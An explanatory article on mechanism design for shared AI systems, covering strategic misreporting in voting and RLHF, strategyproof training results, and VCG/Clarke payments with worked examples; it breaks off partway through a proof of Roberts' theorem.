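# Can side payments make people report their preferences honestly to a shared AI system?

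## Why people misreport preferences to a shared AI system

Many AI systems serve people who want different things from them. A hospital, a school and a software company may all use the same assistant, and whoever runs it has to decide how cautious it should be and whose view counts when they disagree. If people know that their answers will shape the system, some can get a result they prefer by lying about what they want. Economists have long studied the same problem in public decisions. One of their remedies is the side payment, which is money that changes hands alongside the decision, in amounts that remove the incentive to lie. The best-known scheme of this kind is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the effect of their report on everyone else.

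A *stakeholder* is a person, group or organisation whose preferences are meant to shape the AI system. The *operator* collects the stakeholders' statements of what they want, chooses or trains the system, and handles any payments. Each statement is a *report*, which may be a ranking, a list of dollar values or several thousand clicks on the better of two answers. The *outcome* is the system that everyone ends up with. A *mechanism* is a rule that determines the outcome and who pays what, based on the reports. An ordinary vote is a mechanism in which nobody pays. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* in dominant strategies if honest reporting is at least as good for each stakeholder as any other report, whatever the others report. This is a demanding property because it must hold even when the others lie. Computer scientists usually call it *strategyproofness*.

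Developers commonly use people's reported preferences to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. People known as annotators or labelers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a function r that scores every response, so that the probability of a labeler preferring response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

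Fitting a reward model is a statistical problem when the labelers broadly agree, but it becomes a kind of election when they disagree, because one score per response has to represent everyone. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any response, the scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks candidates by how likely a random voter is to prefer them to a random rival.

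### The shared-assistant example

Suppose a hospital, a group of schools and a group of firms share one assistant, and the operator must choose between settings A (cautious), B (balanced) and C (permissive). The table shows what each setting is truly worth to each stakeholder, in thousands of dollars.

| Stakeholder | A (cautious) | B (balanced) | C (permissive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50 | 40 | 0 |
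| Schools | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Firms | 0 | 20 | 65 |
| Total value | 60 | 90 | 85 |

The operator wants the setting with the highest *total value*, the sum of all the stakeholders' values, which economists call social welfare. But the operator cannot see the table and has to ask the stakeholders for their values. If all three answer honestly, the operator chooses B.

The firms get 20 from B and would get 65 from C. If they report 75 for C, its reported total rises to 95, above B's 90, and the operator chooses C. The firms gain 45, the hospital loses 40, and the schools lose 10, so the true total falls from 90 to 85. The firms could also get C by reporting any other value above 70 for it, or by reporting 65 for C and 0 for B.

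The hospital can also gain by lying. If the others report honestly, it can change the outcome from B to A by reporting any value above 80 for A, which gains it 10 but lowers the true total to 60. Only the schools have no reason to misreport, because their favourite wins anyway. If the hospital and the firms both exaggerate, the larger number wins, and since a higher report carries no penalty, neither has a clear point at which to stop. The operator then can't tell from the reports how much each participant cares.

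Asking only for rankings would stop people from inflating their values, but they could still misreport the order. Suppose the operator uses the Borda count, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Honest rankings give B four points, C three and A two. If the firms instead rank A second and B last, although they like A least, all three settings tie on three points. If the operator breaks the tie by drawing lots, the firms can expect (0 + 20 + 65)/3, or about 28, compared with 20 if they had ranked honestly. In RLHF, labelers who sided with the firms would do the same thing by marking cautious responses as better than balanced ones.

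### What voting theory rules out

Counting the rankings differently would not remove the problem. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, every voting rule without money is either open to misreporting or dictatorial if it can produce three or more outcomes and voters may have any preferences. A rule is dictatorial if one particular voter gets their favourite outcome whatever the others report. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for strategic misreporting.

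*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers any procedure in which participants choose among actions and those actions together determine the outcome, without any element of chance. Apart from trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee every participant, whatever their preferences, an action that is best regardless of what the others do. An operator who replaces rankings with star ratings, sliders or a budget of points therefore cannot remove the need for participants to guess how others will use the system.

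Most work on designing strategyproof rules relaxes one of the theorem's conditions. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof because voting for the option you like less can never help you. A rule can also be strategyproof if preferences are restricted. In the example, the settings lie on a line from cautious to permissive, and each stakeholder likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. The operator can then ask stakeholders only for their favourites and choose the middle one. With favourites A, B and C, the operator chooses B, and nobody can gain by lying. The firms' favourite is already at the permissive end, so they can't claim a more extreme one.

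This safety comes from ignoring how much people value each option. If C were worth 650 to the firms instead of 65, the total for C would be 670 against 90 for B, but the middle favourite would still be B.

### One strategic labeler

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended these questions to model training. In their setting, k labelers each compare n given pairs of responses. A labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features of that response (for example, length, caution or politeness), and the labelers differ in their weights. An honest labeler marks the pairs according to their true weights, while a strategic labeler picks false weights and marks the pairs according to those. All the labelers care about the finished *policy*, the rule by which the model responds, and the operator wants the policy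 with the highest average reward across the labelers.

An example with two labelers and two responses shows the incentive to misreport. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Response a contains half a unit of each feature, and response b contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest labels give a total of 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the operator trains the model to give a, and labeler 1 receives 0.5. If labeler 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the reported total for a drops to 0.5. The operator then trains the model to give b, and labeler 1 receives 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar pretence also defeats MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler instead of the average.

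The loss in that case is modest, but in the worst case it is nearly total. This has been proved for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each labeler's weights separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their sum. In the proof's construction with eleven labelers, ten care only about the first feature, with a weight of 1 each. Response a has almost exactly one unit of that feature and nothing else, so its true total is almost 10. Response b has none of the first feature, 0.01 units of a second feature that only the eleventh labeler likes, and almost one unit of a third feature that nobody cares about, so its true total is 0.01. The eleventh labeler claims to care about the third feature with a weight of 10, the largest that the method allows. The reported totals are then 9.9995 for b and 9.9990 for a, so the model learns to give b. The eleventh labeler gains 0.01, and the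 other ten get nothing.

This example is a deliberate worst case, and it relies on a cap loose enough for one person to claim a preference as strong as those of the ten others combined. A tighter cap would block this particular lie, but it would also reduce the honest reports of people with unusually strong preferences.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

An operator could insist on a strategyproof method and accept some loss of quality, but that loss can be large. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of the welfare of the best policy, where k is the number of labelers. This bound holds even with unlimited comparisons.

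The proof turns any election with k voters into a training problem with one prompt, one possible response for each candidate, a separate feature for each response, and one labeler for each voter. Each labeler gets a reward of 1 for the voter's favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice and close to 0 for everything else. If the training method were strategyproof, using it to pick the winner would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either be a dictatorship or choose only between two fixed candidates. Under a dictatorship, the dictator may want a response that everyone else ranks last, while everyone else wants the dictator's second choice. The dictator's favourite then gives a total reward of about 1, while the second choice would have given almost k. A rule limited to two fixed responses is no better, since all the labelers may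 find both nearly worthless.

Choosing at random does not solve the operator's problem either. A later extension of the theorem shows that the only rules involving chance that keep reporting honest are lotteries over dictatorships and over rules confined to two outcomes. These can do badly when each of k labelers has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost k, and with enough alternatives the two-outcome rules rarely select it.

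Setting B in the shared-assistant example is a compromise of this sort, the schools' favourite and the other two stakeholders' second choice. The damage would be mild in that example, though. An operator who picked one of the three stakeholders at random and adopted their favourite setting would get an expected total of (60 + 90 + 85)/3, or about 78, which is 87 per cent of the best possible. The theorem guarantees only that the share is no more than a third for some set of preferences. How often real preferences come close to such a case is an empirical question.

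### Taking the median of the labelers' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for an assumption under which honesty costs less, and find one that allows a relative of the middle-favourite rule. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. From each labeler's comparisons, estimate that labeler's weights by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" of the name), that is, find the weights that make the observed choices most probable.
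2. Draw a region around each estimate that contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability. Its radius shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a whole set of possible medians, one for each way of picking a point from every region.
4. Rate each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the best rating.

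The assumption is that the average feature amounts that policies can produce fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. This means the operator can raise or lower each feature without changing the others. The best policy for a given set of weights then sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum, so only the sign of each median matters.

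Exaggeration is therefore useless when the operator knows the weights exactly. If a labeler likes a feature and the median weight for it is positive, the labeler already has what they want. If the median is negative, the labeler's own weight is already above it, so raising that weight does not move the median. Reporting a negative weight could only make the outcome worse for the labeler. The attack with the irrelevant third feature also fails, because under the assumption the operator could supply that feature without giving up the one that ten people care about.

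Real labels are noisy, and noise can flip the sign of a median near zero, so the guarantee is approximate. With high probability, no labeler can gain more by misreporting than a constant times κ√(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term, where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs each labeler compares. κ measures how poorly the labeler's pairs cover the policies that could result, and it must account for all of them because a lie might steer the model to any one. If all k labelers are honest, the welfare shortfall against the best policy is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with the second term multiplied by a further coverage factor. The shortfall therefore approaches zero as both labelers and comparisons increase, provided that comparisons increase much faster. With 100 labelers and ten features, k√(d/n) drops below 1 only after each labeler has judged more than 100,000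 pairs, ignoring constants and coverage.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these results and run no experiments, so how far the results apply in practice depends on the assumptions. The box assumption is strong, because an assistant cannot be both very brief and very thorough, and trade-offs of that kind are much of what stakeholders argue about. The part of the bound that shrinks with the number of labelers also needs an assumption that the paper does not state. The proof treats the labelers' weights as random draws from a distribution with thin tails and concludes that the median of many draws lies close to their mean. That is true if the distribution is symmetric, but not in general. Suppose that 70 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 30 per cent give it +10. The mean is +2.3 and the median is −1, and adding labelers does not close the gap. The algorithm would turn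 the feature fully down, although people as a whole would gain from having it turned up.

### Voting on one comparison at a time

Newer work that achieves honest reporting in a different way also ignores how strongly people feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that preferences are weighted sums of features, but they treat the deployed system as a long series of choices between two options. The operator settles each choice by a vote that counts only which side each person takes. They prove that every such scheme is strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. Each choice has only two possible results, and a person's total reward is the sum over the choices, so nobody can gain by giving way on one choice to win another.

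One scheme in this family is the *random dictatorship*, in which the operator draws a person at random for each choice and decides as that person would. It can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare when a few people feel very strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured the loss on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the last with 2,387 annotators. The scheme lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in all four, because this pattern of preferences did not arise. That offers some reassurance to operators whose stakeholders resemble those annotators, but less when the stakeholders are a hospital and a group of firms with large and opposite stakes.

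Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF approaches one of these strategyproof votes if the developer pools all labels without regard to who gave them and labelers choose without random error. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two results concern different uses of the labels. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates how strongly each labeler feels and adds up the strengths, so labelers gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues' pooled model faces the same kind of two-way choices in use as in training, and picks each option with a probability that reflects the vote. If a developer instead trains a model to find the highest-scoring of many possible responses, the result is again the Borda count, under which the firms gained by ranking B last.

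### What a payment could add

All the strategyproof methods above keep people honest by ignoring how much they care. Payments can take strength of feeling into account by charging people for changing the outcome. In the shared-assistant example, the firms gain 45 by lying to move the operator from B to C. If they had to pay more than 45 for that move, the lie would leave them worse off, but a stakeholder to whom C was truly worth 650 would still find the move worth paying for. The VCG mechanism sets the charge equal to the loss that the move causes to the others.

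Paying raters for careful work has a different purpose, because a rater with no interest in how the model turns out may still need a reason to read both responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists VCG-style schemes separately from older methods such as the Bayesian truth serum. VCG-style schemes are for participants who could gain by manipulating the training rule, while the older methods reward truthful judgements where nobody can check the answer.

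Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many cases. In theory, though, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when payments are allowed, because it assumes that people can have any preferences over outcomes. With payments, an outcome consists of a setting and a list of who pays what, and everybody prefers to pay less under the same setting. The usual theory also assumes *quasi-linear utility*, which means that a stakeholder's utility is the value of the setting to them minus the money they pay. A dollar is therefore worth the same to the hospital whether the assistant is cautious or permissive.

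## How VCG payments make honest reporting the best choice

The operator can work out the VCG payments from the reports alone:

1. Ask every stakeholder for the dollar value of every setting.
2. Add up the reports and choose the setting with the highest total.
3. Leave out one stakeholder's report and find the highest total that the others could have had. Do this for each stakeholder in turn.
4. Charge each stakeholder that figure minus the total that the others get from the setting chosen in step 2.

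In the shared-assistant example, honest reports total 60 for A, 90 for B and 85 for C, so the operator chooses B. Without the hospital, the totals would be 10, 50 and 85, and C would win. The schools and the firms would then get 85 between them, but they get only 50 from B, so the hospital pays the difference of 35. Without the schools, the totals would be 50, 60 and 65, so C would win again and the schools pay 65 − 60 = 5. Without the firms, B would still win with 70, so the firms pay nothing.

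| Stakeholder | Best total for the others | Others' total under B | Payment | Value of B | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 85 | 50 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Schools | 65 | 60 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Firms | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Economists call a participant *pivotal* if their report changes the outcome, and only pivotal participants pay. Here the hospital and the schools are pivotal. The operator collects 40 in all, and it is hard to use that money without undermining the incentive to report honestly.

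When the operator only added up the reports, the firms gained 45 by overstating the value of C. They can still get C by reporting 75 for it, but the hospital and the schools then get 20 instead of the 70 they would get from B. The firms therefore pay the difference of 50 and keep 65 − 50 = 15, which is less than the 20 they would have had if they had reported honestly.

### A price list for each stakeholder

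Once the others have reported, each setting has a fixed price for the remaining stakeholder. The table gives these prices and, in brackets, what the stakeholder would have left after paying.

| Stakeholder | A (cautious) | B (balanced) | C (permissive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 75 (−25) | 35 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Schools | 15 (−5) | 5 (25) | 0 (20) |
| Firms | 10 (−10) | 0 (20) | 50 (15) |

A stakeholder's report selects a setting from their row but can't change the prices in it. After payments, all three do best with B, even though only the schools prefer it before payments. Each bracketed figure is the setting's total value minus a constant for that row (85 for the hospital, 65 for the schools and 70 for the firms), so after payments everyone ranks the settings by total value.

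The prices also let strong preferences affect the outcome. If C were worth 650 to the firms, they would report 650, pay the same 50 and keep 600. They do better with C than with B whenever C is worth more than 70 to them, since B leaves them with 20 and C costs 50. C's total also overtakes B's at 70.

Reporting honestly is still the best choice when others lie. Suppose the hospital falsely reports that A is worth 150 to it, which makes A the winner. The firms could misreport to change the outcome, but they would have to pay 90 to restore B, which is worth 20 to them, or 140 to get C, which is worth 65. If they report honestly, they get A and pay nothing, which is the best they can do. The hospital's lie leaves it paying 75 for a setting that is worth 50 to it.

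Honest reporting would not be the best choice if stakeholders paid the amounts they reported. The hospital would pay 40 for B and gain nothing, so it would do better to report 36, which still lets B beat C by 86 to 85. The firms could report 0 for everything and get B free. Everyone would again have to guess what the others will report, and if several stakeholders lowered their reports at once, B could lose. Under VCG, the hospital can report 40 and pay only 35, which is the lowest report for B that would have matched C's total. It therefore pays as little as if it had guessed the others' reports perfectly.

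### The general formula and its proof

Take one stakeholder. Let v(x) be the true value of setting x to them, and let W(x) be the sum of the values that everyone else reports for x, honestly or not. If the operator chooses x, the stakeholder pays

p = h − W(x),

where h is any amount that the operator calculates without using this stakeholder's report. Any mechanism that chooses the highest reported total and charges in this way is a *Groves mechanism*, after the economist Theodore Groves. The example uses the *Clarke* or *pivotal* version, after Edward Clarke, in which h is the highest value that W reaches for any setting. For the hospital, h is 85.

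The proof that honesty is best takes four steps:

1. The stakeholder's utility is v(x) − p. **This step uses quasi-linearity.**
2. Substituting the formula for p gives v(x) + W(x) − h.
3. The stakeholder cannot change h, so they want the operator to choose the setting with the highest v(x) + W(x).
4. The operator chooses the setting with the highest sum of the stakeholder's report and W(x). If the report is honest, this is the same sum, so no other report can lead to a better result.

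If the others are honest too, v(x) + W(x) is the true total value, and each stakeholder's utility is that total minus a constant. Without quasi-linearity, the payment would not make the others' values count equally with the stakeholder's own, and the proof would fail.

VCG also assumes that the operator can find the setting with the highest total, which is simple with three settings but much harder when the options are all the models that a training run could produce. It further assumes that each stakeholder knows their own values without needing to learn what the others know. If the schools had information about the risks of C that would change how much the hospital values it, the hospital could honestly report the wrong number.

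The choice of h doesn't affect honesty, but it greatly affects who pays whom. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* points out that the simplest choice is h = 0, but that the operator then pays out a lot of money. In the example, it would pay the hospital 50, the schools 60 and the firms 70, for a total of 180, twice the total value of B. Under Clarke's version, the operator never pays anyone, because the others' total value under the chosen setting cannot exceed the highest total they could get under any setting.

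### Whether taking part is safe

Under Clarke's version, the charge never exceeds the benefit for an honest participant who values every setting at zero or more. Let b be the setting that would win without them, so that h = W(b). The operator chose x over b, so v(x) + W(x) is at least v(b) + W(b). Subtracting W(b) from both sides shows that the participant's utility is at least v(b), which is what they would have got by staying silent and paying nothing. The hospital ends up with 5 instead of the 0 it would get from C, the schools with 25 instead of 20, and the firms with 20 either way.

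Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, call this guarantee an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention", but a participant who has it can still be better off leaving the system. Suppose the hospital's values are all 40 lower, at 10, 0 and −40, because a permissive assistant would do it real harm. The differences between settings are unchanged, so the operator still chooses B and the hospital still pays 35, now for a setting worth 0 to it. Its net value of −35 is better than the −40 it would get from C by staying silent, but worse than the 0 it would get if it could leave and use another assistant. Nisan therefore suggests adapting the rule when values can be negative, by basing h on what would happen if the participant were absent.

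The mechanism also doesn't compensate losers. If C is worth 650 to the firms, the operator chooses C, and the hospital gets nothing, whereas B would have been worth 40 to it. The firms' payment of 50 equals the combined loss of the hospital and the schools, but it doesn't go to them. Tideman and Tullock explain that compensation would give people who expect to lose a reason to exaggerate their losses. They also consider a proposal to demolish someone's house for a park. If the neighbours report a gain larger than the occupant's loss, the occupant loses the house. They suggest restricting which proposals can be considered, for instance by admitting this one only if it includes reasonable compensation. Before asking anyone for values, the operator of a shared assistant could likewise exclude settings that would seriously harm one stakeholder.

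### Why other payments won't work

If a rule always chooses the option with the highest total, almost no gentler payments will keep people honest. In 1977 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that only Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy for such a rule when participants may have any values at all.

The firms' price list shows why. Two reports that lead to the same setting must cost the firms the same, or they would always send the cheaper one. With B worth 20 to the firms, C has the highest total if it is worth more than 70 to them. If C is worth 71, honest reporting gets them C, and they must not prefer B, so C can cost at most 51 more than B. If C is worth 69, honest reporting gets them B, and they must not prefer C, so C must cost at least 49 more. Repeating this with values closer to 70 shows that the difference must be exactly 50. The operator can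 still add the same amount to every price, which is the h in the formula.

This reasoning relies on values close to 70 being possible. If the operator knew that C was worth either 65 or 650 to the firms, any extra charge between 45 and 630 would keep them honest. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) shows that Groves payments remain the only solution if the set of possible values is *smoothly connected*, which roughly means that any possible list of values can change gradually into any other without passing through an impossible one. A set is smoothly connected if it contains every weighted average of its members, as it does when each setting may be worth any amount between zero and some maximum.

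Holmström considered this bad news, because narrowing the range of possible preferences does not usually give the operator new payment rules with better properties, such as payments that add up to zero. Gaps in the range do help. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a more general form of Groves payments to find the most money an operator can raise when the range has gaps, while still choosing the option with the highest total value. An operator of an AI system should not count on such gaps, because stakeholders could plausibly hold almost any value between two extremes.

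### From auctions to public decisions

The idea began with Vickrey (1961), *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which proposed that the highest bidder in a sealed auction pay the second-highest bid. This is the Clarke version for a single item. Without the winner, the item would have gone to the runner-up, so the runner-up's bid measures what the others lose. The same article describes a broader scheme for markets with few buyers or sellers. A public agency collects everyone's supply and demand schedules and sets each trader's prices from the schedules of the others. The agency would run at a loss, because sellers receive more than the market price for most units and buyers pay less. According to Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Vickrey saw no solution to the deficit and turned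 to auctions.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied the principle to setting the quantity of a good that everyone shares. Economists had largely given up hope of getting honest answers about such goods. In Clarke's scheme, society first assigns each person a share of the cost of every unit. The person then pays a fixed charge, which depends on that share and on what the others say they want, plus a variable charge for moving the quantity away from what it would have been without their report. For each extra unit, the variable charge is the cost of the unit minus what the others say it is worth to them. Clarke observed that people who choose separately from their own price schedules all pick the same quantity, just as the hospital, the schools and the firms all pick B. The contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it, which avoids Vickrey's deficit.

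Groves reached a similar scheme by studying a problem inside organisations. In *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973), the head of a conglomerate depends on reports from the managers of its units, and a manager can sometimes raise the unit's profit by sending false information. Paying managers only for correct decisions would require the head to know what those were. Sharing the conglomerate's profits requires less information, but one manager's mistake then cuts everyone's pay. Groves found compensation rules that lead managers to send accurate information and make the best decisions for the whole organisation, without requiring the head to know anything more. Groves and Martin Loeb later showed that the same approach makes honesty a dominant strategy in public decisions. Tideman and Tullock then explained the method in plain terms, using a worked example with three voters and three options.

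### A tax for automated agents

Ephrati and Rosenschein applied the mechanism to artificial intelligence in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (1991). Researchers then mostly expected software agents with different goals to settle their differences by negotiating. Ephrati and Rosenschein argued that much of the purpose of negotiation is to find out what each agent wants, and that a vote with a Clarke tax could do this directly. Their later article, *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996), considers agents that each have a different builder, who can design the agent in any way. If the voting rule makes honesty the dominant strategy, a builder gains nothing by programming an agent to lie about its preferences.

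The agents vote on the next state of the world. In the main example, three agents share a table of toy blocks, and each wants certain blocks in certain places. They choose among six arrangements, and each block move costs 1. Each agent values its goal at what it would cost to reach that goal alone, so the three values are 2, 3 and 4.

The tax gives agents a reason to report their values honestly, but the result also depends on how they work out those values. If the agents give full value to arrangements that achieve their whole goal and zero to the rest, the arrangement that satisfies the third agent wins, and that agent pays a tax of 3. If they give partial credit for achieving parts of a goal, the same arrangement wins, but the tax is 1.5. If they instead subtract the cost of getting from the arrangement to their goal, a compromise one move away from each of the three goals wins, and nobody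 pays.

Someone must also draw up the list of options. Ephrati and Rosenschein build it from the agents' declared goals, combining as many of the desired conditions as can hold together. They warn against letting the program that makes the list also pick the best compromise. In the blocks example, the first agent could then get an arrangement it prefers by adding false conditions to its goal. The operator of a shared assistant could also change the result by leaving an option off the list. Without B, C would beat A by 85 to 60, even if every report were honest.

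Agents that expect a share of the tax also have a reason to increase it. In the version where the compromise wins, the first agent values the winning arrangement at 1. It can misreport so that the group picks an arrangement worth 0 to it, while the other two agents pay 2 each. An equal third of that 4 is about 1.33, which is more than the 1 it loses. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore divide the agents into separate voting groups and give each group's tax to agents outside it. Agents could pay by doing work for others later, which would remove the need for a common currency but require a record of debts.

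Carrying out the decision also takes work, and before voting, the agents must agree how to divide it. If an agent's share depends on the values it reports, the agent has a reason to understate them. If the shares depend on declared goals instead, the agent can lie at that earlier stage. It can declare a goal far from the likely result, do little of the work and still vote for what it wants.

Ephrati and Rosenschein did not build the system. They left open how to stop coalitions of agents from manipulating the tax, and how to make agents pay if they can keep joining new groups to escape their debts. In a follow-up, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, they add that the agents can't keep their preferences private and must rely on a central vote counter. The hospital, the schools and the firms would have the same two problems, since the operator needs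 everyone else's values to calculate anyone's payment.

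## Which ways of combining preferences payments can support

VCG payments make honesty the best choice when the operator wants the highest total value. No payments can make honesty the best choice under *maximin*, the rule that picks the outcome whose worst-off stakeholder does best. If people may value outcomes in any way, payments can support only rules that pick the highest total, possibly after giving some stakeholders more weight and adding a bonus to some outcomes. The operator has to fix the weights and bonuses before seeing the reports.

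### A price test for any rule

Any payments that keep reporting honest give each stakeholder a fixed price list, as VCG payments do. Suppose that a change in one stakeholder's values moves the choice from a to b while the others' reports stay the same. Under the old values, the extra price of b over a must be at least b's extra value to the stakeholder, or they would prefer to buy b. Under the new values, the extra price must be at most b's extra value, or they would prefer a. Both can hold only if b's value to them, relative to a, has not fallen. Economists call this condition *weak monotonicity*. Nisan adds a partial converse for rules that don't use chance. If every weighted average of two possible sets of values is also a possible set, any such rule that satisfies weak monotonicity has payments that keep reporting honest.

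Choosing the option with the highest total value always passes the test, because a change in one stakeholder's values can switch the choice from a to b only if the new values favour b over a more strongly than the old ones did. Maximin can fail the test. For example, suppose Ann values a at 10 and b at 5, and Ben's values for a and b are one of two pairs.

| Ben's values for a and b | Lowest value under a | Lowest value under b | Maximin picks | Extra price of b for Ben |
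|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | 6 | 5 | a | at least 14 |
| 4 and 10 | 4 | 5 | b | at most 6 |

No price meets both requirements. At an extra price of 10, Ben would lie in either case. If his values are 6 and 20, he claims 4 and 10, gets b and keeps 10 instead of 6. If his values are 4 and 10, he claims 6 and 20, gets a and keeps 4 instead of nothing.

Maximin depends on how well off each person would be under each outcome, but a price reveals only how much more someone values one outcome than another. Maximin picks b in the second case because a would leave Ben with only 4, even though his preference for b over a is weaker than in the first case.

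Nash welfare multiplies people's values instead of adding them, which favours balanced outcomes less strictly than maximin does. It fails for the same reason. With Ann's values unchanged, suppose Ben values a at 12 and b at 20. The products are 120 for a and 100 for b, so the rule picks a, and b must cost him at least 8 more than a to keep him honest. If he instead values a at 2 and b at 5, the products are 20 and 25, so the rule picks b, and b can cost him at most 3 more than a.

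Payments also cannot support a rule that guarantees everybody a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, with maximin as a special case, but they treat these separately from their strategyproof schemes. Suppose the operator picks the highest total among outcomes that leave everybody with at least 10, and Ann now values a and b at 30 and 10. If Ben values them at 11 and 30, a wins by 41 to 40, so b must cost him at least 19 more than a to keep him from misreporting to get it. If he values them at 9 and 12, a would leave him below the minimum, so b wins and can cost him at most 3 more than a, which contradicts the first requirement.

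An operator can still train a model for its worst-off users if it learns how they fare from something other than their own reports, such as measured error rates. It can also rely on raters who have no stake in the result. But if it asks people who do have a stake for their values and applies maximin or Nash welfare to the answers, some of them may gain by lying, whatever payments it charges them.

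### Roberts' theorem

In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts worked out which rules payments can support when preferences are unrestricted. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem precisely and prove it. It has four conditions:

1. The rule picks an outcome from the reports without any element of chance.
2. There are at least three outcomes, and the rule picks each of them for some set of reports.
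3. Each stakeholder may attach any number to each outcome, however large or negative.
4. Utility is quasi-linear. (*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) replaces this condition with others.)

If payments make honesty a dominant strategy for such a rule, the rule must be an *affine maximizer*. This means that there is a weight wᵢ for each stakeholder and a fixed bonus c(x) for each outcome, and the rule always picks the outcome x with the highest

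c(x) + w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where vᵢ(x) is stakeholder i's reported value. No weight is negative and at least one is positive. Equal weights and no bonuses give the highest total. A single positive weight gives a dictatorship, the only kind of rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves when there are no payments.

A stakeholder with a positive weight pays

pᵢ = hᵢ − [c(x) + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ(x)]/wᵢ,

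where the sum runs over everyone else and hᵢ does not depend on i's report. The proof for Groves payments carries over, because multiplying the stakeholder's utility by wᵢ gives the operator's own objective minus a constant. The Clarke version sets hᵢ at the highest value that the bracket divided by wᵢ reaches for any outcome.

The next table applies the formula to the shared assistant, in thousands of dollars. Honest reports lead to B in all three rows.

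| Rule | Hospital pays | Schools pay | Firms pay | Price of C for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no bonuses | 35 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Weight of 2 for the hospital | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Bonus of −20 for C | 15 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Doubling the hospital's weight reduces what it pays for its influence, because the formula divides the others' loss by that weight. It also raises what the firms would have to pay for C, because the hospital's loss of 40 now counts as 80. C would win only if it were worth more than 110 to the firms, up from 70.

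Payments cannot support every affine maximizer that gives someone a weight of zero. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) describes one that always picks one of the first person's favourites and breaks ties by choosing whichever of them the second person likes least, which gives the second person a reason to lie. The exact statement therefore requires that payments can also support the tie-breaking rule.

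Carbajal and colleagues also extend the theorem to infinitely many outcomes, such as every position on a slider from cautious to permissive. It holds if the outcomes form a compact metric space (a closed interval, for instance) and stakeholders' valuations can be any continuous function of the outcome.

### How the proof reaches a weighted sum

Mishra and Sen start with rules that are *neutral*, meaning that they treat all outcomes alike:

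1. Suppose the rule picks a, and then every stakeholder's value for a rises relative to every other outcome. The rule must still pick a. Roberts called this property *positive association of differences*. It follows from weak monotonicity if the stakeholders' values change one person at a time, since none of these changes can move the choice away from a.
2. Write everyone's values for an outcome as a list, such as (10, 6) for Ann's and Ben's values for a. Positive association implies that the comparison between two lists does not depend on the other lists available. With three or more outcomes, the comparisons must also be consistent: if one list beats another and that one beats a third, the first beats the third. The rule therefore ranks all possible lists.
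3. Adding the same amounts to both lists leaves their order unchanged, because nobody's value for one outcome relative to the other has changed.
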